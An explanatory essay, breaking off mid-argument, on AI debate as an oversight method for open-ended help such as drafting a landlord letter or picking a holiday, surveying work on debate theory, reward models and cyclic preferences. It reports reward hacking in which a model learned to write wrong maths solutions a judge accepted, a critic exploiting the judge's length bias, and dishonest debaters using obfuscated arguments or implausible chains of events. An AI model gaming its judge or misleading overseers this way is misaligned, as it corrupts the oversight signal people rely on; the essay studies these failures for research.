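# AI debate for open-ended and value-laden help: judging which of two drafts or plans serves a user better

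## How AI debate works, and how a request for help differs from a question with an answer

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results are hard for people to check. Two AI systems argue against each other, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one of several methods, known as scalable oversight, that aim to let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

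The theory of debate and nearly every experiment on it deal with questions that have a correct answer. Many requests to an AI assistant, such as for a letter, a travel plan, or a view on whether to take a job, have no single correct answer. Two drafts of a letter may both be free of errors, but a developer training the assistant still needs a way to tell which serves the user better.

### The rules of the game

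In its simplest form the game has two agents, a human judge and five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

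Step 4 needs an instruction, and the example Irving and colleagues offer is to give the win to the agent who "said the most useful true thing". This sets two standards, usefulness and truth, but most of the later experiments have scored only truth.

The judge may be far weaker than the debaters. A novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch a second copy of the program play its best reply, follow the game to its end, and count the points. Debate is supposed to work the same way. One debater names a flaw, the other names a flaw in that objection, and they continue until they reach a statement the judge can check unaided. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The judge sees only one path through it, but can treat that path as evidence about the whole tree because two strong opponents chose it.

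Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs. They model the judge as a fast algorithm H that reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. An agent working alone on a question q has to find an answer x that the judge accepts: ∃x. H(q, x) = 1. With an opponent, the answer also has to survive every objection y: ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge with no help can settle only the much smaller class P. Because H can only return true or false, it has no output for cases where the answer depends on who is asking.

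All of this happens in training. Once the agents have learned to play, the developer can stop the game after step 2 and give the user the opening answer, with no opponent or judge. The hope is that an agent trained against opponents that point out its mistakes will have learned to write good opening answers.

Researchers have mostly tested debate by having people or finished models argue, without training them to do it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate in full reinforcement learning, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One Gemini model solved a maths problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob", and a weaker Gemini model acted as judge, voting eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. In a comparison run without Bob, Alice learned to write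 wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward climbed while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher, at roughly 75%, and held up for many more training steps. The judge favoured long answers, so Bob won on almost every problem by writing at length until the researchers limited the length of critiques.

Kenton and colleagues chose maths because an answer key let them measure all this. They think debate matters most for tasks such as "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs", which have no answer key.

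### Why lying should lose

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If Alice says something false and Bob can expose it with a reply the judge can follow, Alice loses, and training steers her away from false statements. If the claim holds, the hope is that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's Nash equilibria, the states in which neither agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that might hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

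It also depends on what researchers call ground truth, an answer that is correct whatever the judge decides. Without it, no statement would be a lie that an opponent could refute. Formal work on debate builds in this assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) represents human judgement as an oracle, a function that takes any small question and returns yes or no, and assumes that every problem has a correct answer. The debaters split a claim into smaller claims until they reach one that the oracle can answer directly. Honesty wins because the oracle's answer at that point counts as the truth.

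Even when every question has a right answer, the claim about lying can fail. A debater can make a long argument with a mistake hidden in it, and an equally able opponent may have no efficient way to find it. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Li and colleagues prove that their version of the rules handles them for one class of problems, those that debaters can break into smaller claims so that the conclusion does not depend on only a few of them.

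### Consultancy, amplification and reward models

Researchers usually test whether a second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system (or a person playing its part) argues for one answer and no one argues against it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges hard reading-comprehension questions about short stories. Only the debaters and consultants could read the stories, but they could show the judges short quotations. Each consultant argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. When people did the arguing, judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 did it, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

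Amplification is a related training method. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. A person splits a hard question into smaller questions, an AI system answers those, the person assembles the answers, and the system trains on the result. Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better. Both methods depend on breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, which is called decomposition.

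A reward model learns to predict judges' verdicts, then scores the assistant's outputs in their place during training. Debate would probably need one too, since people have no time to read every debate. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common method, Bradley-Terry. It gives each response a single score r and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at logistic(r_A − r_B), so equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near certainty. Because the score depends only on the request and the response, two users who type the same words get the same ranking, however different their situations are.

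### What "helpful" means in training

Developers already train assistants on comparisons between two responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to bring an Anthropic model any text-based task, including editing documents and discussing plans and decisions. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit" rather than defining "helpful". The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train the assistant.

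*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists five things for the assistant to attend to when helping a user: what the user wants from this exchange, the deeper goal behind the request, the unstated standards a response should meet, the user's right to make their own decisions, and the user's long-term wellbeing. Anthropic also wants the assistant to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

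By this definition, a response is helpful to a particular person, so the same letter can be right for one tenant and wrong for another. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's own written standards, draws a similar contrast with maths. A capable model can often work out what to do when success has an objective test, but it cannot determine from intelligence alone which tradeoffs to make between things people value.

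### A message to a landlord

Suppose a user's heating has broken and they ask an assistant to write a message to their landlord. The assistant writes two drafts. Draft A is firm, cites the law on repairs and sets a deadline. Draft B is friendly and asks for a date when someone could come. The user has not mentioned how they get on with the landlord or how long they can stand the cold. The better draft depends on these details, so the request is underspecified. In the debate game, the two drafts are the opening answers. One debater argues for A and the other for B, and the assistant learns to write more like whichever draft wins.

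Some of the debaters' arguments will concern plain fact. The debater for B may object that draft A cites the wrong statute, or that its deadline gives the landlord less time than the law does. The other debater can quote the statute for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues' claim about lying applies directly here, because the statute's wording doesn't depend on the judge's opinions and a debater can refute a false account of it briefly and decisively. The stories in the experiment by Michael and colleagues served the same purpose as the statute. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) suggests that debate can still help when the judge has strong opinions about landlords. In that study, people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease, and debate moved them towards the facts more effectively than consultancy did.

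The next question is a forecast of whether the firm tone will hurt the user's chances when the lease comes up for renewal. It has a true answer, but nobody can look it up during the debate, and nobody will ever fully learn it, because the user will send only one of the drafts. Irving and colleagues describe a more abstract version of this problem. When a debate is about how an uncertain process will unfold, a dishonest debater can pick chance events that each sound plausible but are very unlikely to all happen. For example, the debater might claim that the landlord will take offence and complain to his agent, who will happen to have another tenant waiting, and the lease will lapse. The opponent can answer with an equally plausible story that ends well, but that reply works just as well against a sound forecast as against a misleading one. Irving and colleagues left this problem open, though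 elsewhere in the paper they suggest that debaters attach a level of confidence to each point, so that an opponent can attack overstatement. That would help here, as would checking what the forecast rests on, such as the renewal clause in the lease. Even then, many lies about the future would not be easy to refute.

The debaters may also disagree about whether this user cares more about a quick repair or good relations. This is a fact that the user probably knows, but the judge and the debaters don't. Irving and colleagues observe that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, a debater who claims that the user wants speed above all risks very little, because the opponent has no evidence to show the judge. The difficulty hardly arises in the founding paper's own example, a choice of holiday, because the judge can rank the destinations.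 A judge who rates drafts for a stranger doesn't know the stranger's preferences, but the conversation may contain clues. If the user has mentioned a baby in the flat, or a landlord who once fixed the boiler on a Sunday, a debater can quote the remark, which makes the dispute more like the one about the statute. Asking the user would reveal the preference directly.

The remaining factor is taste in prose, meaning a preference of the judge that the user may not share and that no fact in the debate could show to be mistaken. For example, the judge may like short sentences or find "I trust this finds you well" unbearable. If one debater calls draft A curt and ugly, it is unclear what would refute this. The opponent can call the draft crisp, but neither debater has lied, so the claim that lies are harder to make than to refute has no clear meaning here.

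One way to rescue the claim about lying is to change what counts as a lie. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that liars must believe that what they say is false, and they test debate on moral dilemmas and contested opinions with no answer key. They recorded four models' positions on 145 such questions, then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own and let it choose a side. The models tended to take the judge's side, but they argued more persuasively when they defended their original position. Carro and colleagues read the second result as support for the claim about lying, but it is thin support in the case of the landlord letter. A judge who could perfectly detect which debater was insincere would learn what that model preferred, but not which draft suits the tenant.

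Experiments on checkable tasks point to the same gap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used code and logic problems, a critic helped the judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. A critic can know the statute better than the judge does, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a critic to be better than the judge at the judge's own taste.

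These kinds of dispute sometimes overlap. "Draft A is too long" may be a forecast that the landlord will stop reading, even if it sounds like a matter of taste, and a good opponent could make the debater state that forecast explicitly. Still, pure errors seem to make up a modest share of what people disagree about when they compare responses. Zhang and colleagues examined two large datasets in which several people had rated the same pair of responses, and labelled a sample of the disagreements by hand. Errors played a part in 14% of the sample from one dataset and 24% from the other. An unclear request played a part in 20% and 22%, aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%, and length in 38% and 44%; a single disagreement could have several causes. These figures probably understate what debate could do about facts, because an error that every rater missed would not have caused a disagreement.

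There are four views about what a judge should do with such a mixture. Irving and colleagues' holiday example suggests that the debaters should supply the facts and the judge should compare the options. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, set a harder target, the choice the judge would make on reflection, with more knowledge, more time and fewer biases. A developer could instead write the values down in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for their models, and have the judge apply them. The fourth view is sceptical and holds that judgements about help may not break into pieces that a debate can settle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lends support to this view by raising doubts about how debate adds up overlapping pieces of evidence.

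## First view: debaters supply the facts and the judge compares the options

Irving and colleagues' first example of a natural-language debate is a request for advice: "Where should I go on vacation?" The question has no answer key, but the person asking can usually say which of two places they would rather visit, and mostly lacks information about the places. On this view, value-laden questions are no special problem for debate, because the debaters can supply facts about passports, flights and weather, and the judge, who knows what they like, can use those facts to choose.

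### The holiday debate, move by move

Alice opens by proposing Alaska. The judge learns very little from this alone, because there may be a better destination that nobody has mentioned. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge goes back to favoring Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

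The debate stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. The judge might have felt sure after Bob's first move, having forgotten about the passport, and again after Alice's objection, not knowing about the expedited service. Debaters also have to stick to their answers. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won immediately, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be odd in a conversation between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they have in mind agents at the end of training, which open with their best answer.

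The debaters leave out most facts about the two places. They don't mention Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers, because neither would have changed the result.

### Why two rounds can be enough

If the judge had known all the facts, the two opening answers would have settled the matter. Alice names a destination x, Bob names a destination y, and the judge picks one. If the judge prefers any place at all to x, Bob can name it and win. Alice is safe only if she opens with the best destination. In the notation for a two-round game:

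∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the request, and H(q, x, y) = 1 means that the judge likes x at least as much as y. The formula means "there is an x such that for all y, the judge likes x at least as much as y". "At least as much" covers the case where Bob names the same place as Alice. The moves about the passport are extra rounds, added because the judge may lack a relevant fact when first comparing the options. Each extra round gives a debater the chance to supply one.

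Amplification needs more steps for the same request. A person who can compare only two destinations at a time has to split the list in half, get the best of each half from the AI, and compare the two winners. Each half is split the same way, down to single pairs. The depth grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so a thousand destinations take about ten levels and a million take about twenty. Debate stays at two steps because Bob has learned in training which rival to name and doesn't have to go through the list in front of the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification can have the same shortcut if the part that asks the smaller questions trains against the part that answers them.

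### Correct according to whom?

In the complexity argument, H checks whether a statement is true. If H reports a preference instead, the rules stay the same, but the winning x is the destination that this judge likes at least as much as any other. With a judge who hates heat, the same debaters could argue just as well, without lying, and settle on Alaska. Each result is correct for its judge, since correctness here depends only on the judge's preferences.

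The PSPACE theorem doesn't help to choose between the two judges, because it assumes a judge chosen to suit a given problem. A developer who hires raters starts with the judges instead, and their preferences define the problem the debate will solve.

Someone who holds this view can accept all of that. If the judge is the person going on holiday, "best according to H" is what they asked for. Judging also takes little effort. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the theory of voting to AI training, notes that people are far better at recognising behaviour they find acceptable than at spelling out what makes it so. Most people would struggle to write down everything they want from a holiday, but they can choose between two, and with a debate they learn about the passport before they choose.

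Later theory keeps the assumption and makes it more explicit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be correct, "where correctness is defined by human judgement". They model that judgement as a black-box oracle, which gives a yes or no without reasons. They then imagine a complete review of the contract, which follows written instructions and consults the oracle wherever it needs a human opinion. The right answer is, by definition, whatever the complete review would conclude. A debate has to match it in two respects:

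- **Completeness.** If the review would approve the contract, a debater who honestly defends it wins with a probability above one half, whatever the opponent does.
- **Soundness.** If the review would reject the contract, an honest critic keeps the defender's chance of winning below one half, whatever the defender does.

In one of their protocols, Alice writes out the whole review, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is.

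This guarantees that a short process agrees with a long one. If the person behind the oracle likes pompous contracts, both the complete review and the debate will approve them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses both "human judgement" and "ground-truth oracle" as names for the same function. In the paper's example of a dispute over which version of a software library a company is running, the two could differ because the person could be wrong. The person can hardly be wrong about which of two holidays they prefer, so in this respect the assumption that the two match fits the holiday better than it fits many questions of fact.

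Treating human judgment as a black box has drawbacks, though. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theory of debate does this, and they prove that no protocol limited to yes-or-no verdicts can do substantially better than theirs on the problems they study. To go further, researchers would have to use something about how people reach their verdicts. A more immediate problem for requests for help is that a bare "no" to Bali might rest on a dislike of heat or on a false belief about passports, and the theory doesn't distinguish between them.

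In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) describe a person's "true preferences" as a function from the state of the world to the action the person wants. The function is hard for people to compute, for instance because it involves long-term planning, but easy for an AI. They expect an AI's main advantage to come more from having learned facts about the world that people haven't than from raw computation, which fits the view that debaters supply the facts. In their model, each valid judge determines exactly one function as the truth. The debaters don't know which judge they have, so they must work out the function from the verdicts.

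Mistaken verdicts can then do a lot of damage. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best possible learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is faithful, but on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run. The constructed problems are worst cases, and a few tired raters may do much less harm in practice. In some of their problems, debaters who oppose each other never learn the judge's standard, while debaters who cooperate learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. This second result is more awkward for this view, because an assistant that gives advice has to learn what somebody wants, and debate relies on opposition to keep it honest while it does so.

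### When the debaters make claims about the user

Irving and Askell retell the holiday debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, this time with an assistant that "has knowledge of people's values". Red proposes Alaska and Blue proposes Bali. In one version of the debate, Red objects that Bali is far too hot, and Blue answers, "You prefer too hot to too cold." Red says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, Blue points out that it is January, and Red loses.

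Blue's remark about hot and cold concerns a preference, but in the debate it is a factual claim that the judge can check with a moment's thought. Irving and Askell's tree of other ways the debate could have gone contains more claims of this sort, such as "You hate jet lag" and the objection that a remedy hasn't worked for this person in the past. This is a strength of the view, because many apparent disagreements about values are disagreements about what one person is like, and evidence can help settle some of them.

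All of this depends on the judge being the traveller, as in both versions of the example. A hired rater who reads the same transcript can't check Blue's remark by introspection. She might reject it because she can't stand heat herself, even though the traveller's preferences are the ones that matter. Or she might take Blue's word for it, and then Red, like the debaters over the landlord letter, has no evidence to show her.

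Developers could have people judge debates about their own requests. The crowdworkers who trained Anthropic's early assistant were partly in this position, though a worker who invents a request for the job has less at stake than a real traveller. Quoting the user's earlier messages would help here, as it does with the landlord letter, provided the debaters can't fake the quotations. But users have many preferences that they never mention in a message.

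### Preferences that go round in a circle

The two-round argument assumed that the judge can rank the destinations. Strictly it needs a little less, namely one option that the judge likes at least as much as each of the others. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet winner. Sometimes there isn't one, even when the judge has no trouble with any single pair. (Irving and colleagues also let a debater argue that two destinations are too dissimilar to compare, which is a different problem.)

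Take a user in London with a week off and three possible plans:

| Plan | Cost | Weather | Journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage in Wales | £400 | Rain | 4 hours |
| Apartment in Crete | £700 | Sun | 7 hours |
| Hotel in Brighton | £900 | Mixed | 1 hour |

The judge prefers whichever plan is better on two of the three counts. Wales beats Crete on cost and journey. Crete beats Brighton on cost and weather. Brighton beats Wales on weather and journey. Whatever Alice opens with, Bob has a reply that the judge prefers, so no x holds up against every y and the formula above is false. Bob wins every time without saying anything untrue. If the rules let the debaters keep proposing new plans, the judge's preference would keep cycling until time ran out, and the user's choice of holiday would depend on who spoke last.

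Speaking last matters far less when there is a right answer. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, two agents argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and revealed six pixels between them to a judge who couldn't see the rest. When the lying agent had to commit to a digit at the start, the honest agent won 87% of the time if it moved first and 90% if it moved second. In the holiday example, both debaters also commit to a plan at the start, but the speaking order decides the winner. A developer could detect this by running each debate twice with the order swapped, one of the remedies Irving and colleagues suggest for an unfair order of play.

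They also suggest having both debaters answer at the same time. With these three plans, that turns the debate into rock, paper, scissors. A debater who always proposes Wales will lose to one who has learned to propose Brighton. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that an equilibrium in which the players always give one fixed answer exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Without one, a debater does best by mixing answers, here by proposing each plan a third of the time. Theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery, and Halpern and colleagues describe training methods that aim for it. The mixture would at least rule out a fourth plan that loses to all three, but two users with the same request and the same tastes could get different advice by chance.

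A defender can reply that this judge is judging badly, because counting the points on which a plan is ahead ignores how far ahead it is. If the judge put a price on an hour of travel and on a day of sunshine, every plan would have a single total, and the judge's preferences couldn't form a cycle. A good debater could encourage the judge to weigh the size of each difference by pointing out that Brighton saves three hours over Wales and costs £500 more.

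That works for one judge but not for a panel. Suppose the first judge cares only about cost, the second only about weather and the third only about the journey. Each has a consistent ranking, yet if they vote on each pair, the majority prefers Wales to Crete, Crete to Brighton and Brighton to Wales. No judge has made a mistake that a debater could correct. Irving and colleagues propose a majority vote as a remedy for judges who believe what they want to hear. That is sensible for errors about passports, but a vote on preferences can produce a cycle like this one.

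The judges' preferences still form a circle, but the reward model's scores don't show it. Halpern and colleagues explain that the usual Bradley-Terry method, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of comparisons a response wins against the pool of candidates. In the holiday example, every plan wins two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other, so all three score 0.50. The model then predicts even odds for pairs on which the judges split two to one. The scores also depend on which plans are in the pool. If the pool also contains a slightly reworded copy of the Crete plan, and a plan's comparison with itself counts as half a win, Wales rises to 0.54 and ranks first, while Crete stays at 0.50 and Brighton drops to 0.46.

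### How common the circles are

Most of the recent measurements are of language models acting as judges, so they provide little direct evidence about people. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare responses from three models at a time. It was inconsistent on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in quality. Position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt, caused some of this inconsistency. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

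These models are old, and there is some evidence that more capable ones are more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between a model's capability and how often its choices formed a circle in a test based on Quora questions. The correlation was −0.60 among the 14 models without a strong position bias.

Two other findings cast some doubt on the ranking assumption. The first is the rise that Xu and colleagues saw for close options, which matters because two competent drafts of a letter are usually close. The second comes from *Back to Blackwell*, in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge several responses to each of 100 prompts. Circles became frequent once there were enough responses to compare. They also counted the prompts for which no response beat all the others. This count is more relevant to debate, because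 a circle among poor responses does no harm if one good response beats them all. Both problems became less common, but did not disappear, when the model judged each item on a checklist separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

Some of the circles may arise the same way as the one on the panel of three. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model can switch between several rankings from one sample to the next. Each ranking is consistent, and the circle appears only when researchers pool the samples. If that is right, a developer who averages many verdicts from one AI judge may unknowingly be combining different rankings, as a panel's vote does.

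### The landlord drafts

This view handles the message about the broken heating rather well if the tenant is the judge. If Alice opens with the firm draft, Bob can answer with the friendly one or any other message he can write, just as he could name any destination. He can therefore propose a third draft that neither the tenant nor the developer had thought of. His message might politely ask for a visit by Friday and mention the law on repairs in the last line. If the tenant prefers it, Alice loses and has a reason to open with something like it next time.

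The later rounds bring in facts. Alice might point out that the landlord ignored a polite message last month, and Bob might note that the lease comes up for renewal in the spring. The tenant can check both claims against their inbox and lease. The debaters can then leave the tenant to decide how much cold they will put up with to stay on good terms. Another tenant with the same landlord but a new baby may well choose the firm draft, and on this view both tenants have chosen correctly.

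A hired rater can also check the old message and the lease if the debaters can quote them, but she still makes the final comparison herself. If she once had a landlord who did nothing until she threatened him, she may pick the firm draft even after a flawless debate, and training will push the assistant towards firm drafts for tenants who want something else. To avoid that, developers would need raters whose circumstances resemble the user's, or users who judge some of the drafts written for them.

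## Second view: the target is what the judge would choose on reflection

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines human values, roughly, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with allowance for differences between groups. Suppose a rater picks the firm draft because of her own old landlord. If judging meant only reporting a preference, her verdict would stand. Irving and Askell would treat it as a first answer that argument might correct. If she would drop the preference after thinking it over, it isn't one of her values in their sense, however strongly she feels it today.

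### Choosing in light of an argument

Irving and Askell give four reasons why people can be wrong when asked directly what is better. People have biases, such as favouring their own group. They lack knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to judge whether an injury counts as malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thought than anyone can give them. The right answer can also depend on local custom, so someone from elsewhere may get it wrong. All four could affect a verdict on the landlord letter. For example, how blunt a tenant can be without giving offence varies from place to place.

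They therefore suggest asking "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" instead of "Do you prefer A or B?" They expect direct answers to reflect mostly quick, intuitive judgement, and they want slower, deliberate judgement to play a part too. V(A, B) is the draft the judge picks after reading only the two drafts, and V(A, B | S) is the one she picks after also hearing S. Ordinary comparisons train the assistant on V(A, B), while debate trains it on V(A, B | S), where S is the transcript of an argument between two opponents who each looked for the points most likely to persuade her.

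In the holiday debate, S was mostly facts about passports and weather, but it can also include a point about the judge's own reasoning. The debater for the friendly draft might say that people who have had one bad landlord tend to expect the worst of the next, and that this landlord once fixed the boiler on a Sunday. If the rater then switches to the friendly draft, her first choice was only a starting point.

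Irving and Askell propose a test with the same structure. They describe an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, under either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a reply even when the résumés were otherwise identical. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate, so that someone could object to a decision based on the name. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Similarly, the rater can agree that her old landlord shouldn't determine her choice of letter, even if there is no fact about which letter is best.

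Philosophers call the end point of this kind of correction reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell describe it as the answer a person would give with help avoiding their biases, all the knowledge in the world, and as long as they liked to think. Nobody can meet those conditions, so Irving and Askell offer debate as an approximation.

They are cautious about the ideal, quoting the economist Robert Sugden's warning that a human being is not a perfectly rational creature inside an "error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, removing the errors may not uncover a complete set of preferences. Irving and Askell reply that debate doesn't need people to have consistent values, because an argument can still persuade a judge who relies on intuition and emotion. That makes debate usable with real people, but it doesn't show that longer arguments would bring a judge closer to any particular answer.

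### An amplifier with a threshold

Argument can also make a judge worse. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias may reach an unbiased verdict, but one who enjoys hearing her bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and training will give her better and better versions of what she already believed. They suggest there may be a threshold of ability above which debate improves people's judgement and below which it worsens it.

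Condorcet's jury theorem, which they mention when discussing teams of judges, is a simple case of such a threshold. Suppose judges vote independently on a question with two answers, and each is right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 2%. The threshold is 50%, below which majority voting makes the group less accurate than a single judge.

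Debate is not a vote, and nobody has derived a similar figure for it. Irving and Askell call their threshold model "only intuition". The range between clearly good and clearly bad judges could be very wide, or the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The second seems likely for the landlord letter, because a rater might be well above the threshold when the debaters argue about a statute she can read, and below it when they argue about whether landlords deserve courtesy.

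Researchers need questions with known answers to find out which side of the threshold a judge is on. Irving and Askell suggest starting with such questions and looking for "superjudges". The term is modeled on the superforecasters of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Irving and Askell also ask whether skill at judging carries over from one domain to another. This matters because a superjudge would be identified using questions about science or law, and a developer would then rely on her for questions about tone, where nobody can check her judgments.

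### When disagreement survives

Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about some things even at reflective equilibrium. They count an AI system as aligned if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses actions that are acceptable whichever answer is right. If it can't find such an action, it can hand the question back to people for further deliberation. A driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right immediately, but Irving and Askell believe that for long-term safety, inaction is usually a safe fallback. It may not be the best choice, but it leaves the world roughly as it would be without powerful AI.

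This is sensible advice for a decision that could be catastrophic. The tenant's problem is smaller, and inaction means another night without heating. If the assistant declines to write anything because reasonable people differ about tone, it makes the outcome worse by everyone's standards.

People who disagree can often accept the same draft. A message that politely asks a landlord to visit by Friday and mentions the law in its last line would probably satisfy people with different views on how to treat landlords. But compromise doesn't always work. A eulogy that is half jokes and half solemn may please nobody in the family, and a user who asks whether to resign must either resign or stay.

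Deliberation is easier to arrange, because the person who can settle the matter is already in the conversation. The assistant can ask how the tenant gets on with the landlord, or send both drafts with a sentence about when to use each. Training is harder, because a debate about two finished drafts has to end in some kind of signal. Irving and Askell allow ties, and say the most powerful intervention is "to give up" on questions that people can't answer reliably. A developer could follow this advice by discarding comparisons that depend on an unresolved disagreement. The tone of the assistant's letters would then come from whatever else it had learned, such as the letters in its earlier training data.

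Leaving the disagreement out of the reward may still be better than hiding it in an average. In *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, an online discussion of the paper, a social scientist worried that the research would average across cultural value systems and produce a result representing none of them. The worry applies to any developer who pools raters from several countries and trains on a single politeness score.

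### Why correct a preference at all?

Philosophers have debated a similar standard for decades. Ideal-adviser theories hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want for you. These theories are appealing because actual desires are often mistaken. For example, someone may want to drink from a glass because they think it contains water when it contains bleach.

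David Enoch, a critic of these theories, argues that their defenders have no good reason to appeal to the desires of an improved version of a person instead of her actual desires. It makes sense to replace the battery in a watch, because there is a true time that the watch might fail to show. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct, even with a flat battery. Likewise, if the judge's preference makes one draft better than the other, it is unclear why her considered preference should count for more than her first one.

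Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that reflection does have something to get right, namely what each option is really like. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between samples, keep them equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours. These precautions improve the test even though nobody knows in advance which flavour ought to win.

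This is a good defence of much of what debaters do. The rater needs an accurate picture of how each draft would turn out for the tenant, and debaters can improve that picture without anyone deciding beforehand which draft is better. The defence is weaker when a debater accepts the rater's picture and tries to change how much she cares about good relations with a landlord. An argument can still sway her then, even though she may have no mistake left to correct.

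### The same arguments in two orders

Varying the order of the flavours is a sensible precaution because order can affect the result, and there is evidence that it also affects choices between described options. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) summarises two decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, rather than recalling ones they already had. Equivalent ways of asking can therefore produce systematically different answers.

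Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, led people to choose a restaurant that their own earlier answers had ranked lower. Participants first chose between two restaurants. Later, they adjusted a third until it was as attractive to them as the one they had rejected, so it should have lost to their favourite. In a second session, they chose between the adjusted restaurant and their favourite, and the researchers presented information supporting the adjusted one first. Once it was ahead, people tended to interpret later information in its favour and to choose it. They were unlikely to notice this distortion, and those who chose the inferior restaurant were as confident as those who chose the better one. Preferences between restaurants may be rather weak, so the effect could be smaller for choices that people care about more. Russo (2010) later applied the same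 order effect to persuasion, which is closer to what debaters do.

A simple model shows how this could affect the verdict on the landlord letter. Suppose a judge hears the same four true points in two debates. Each point has a weight, which is positive if it favours the firm draft and negative if it favours the friendly one. After the first point, the judge shifts the weight of each new point by 1 towards whichever draft is ahead. The debaters take turns, and the two debates differ only in who starts.

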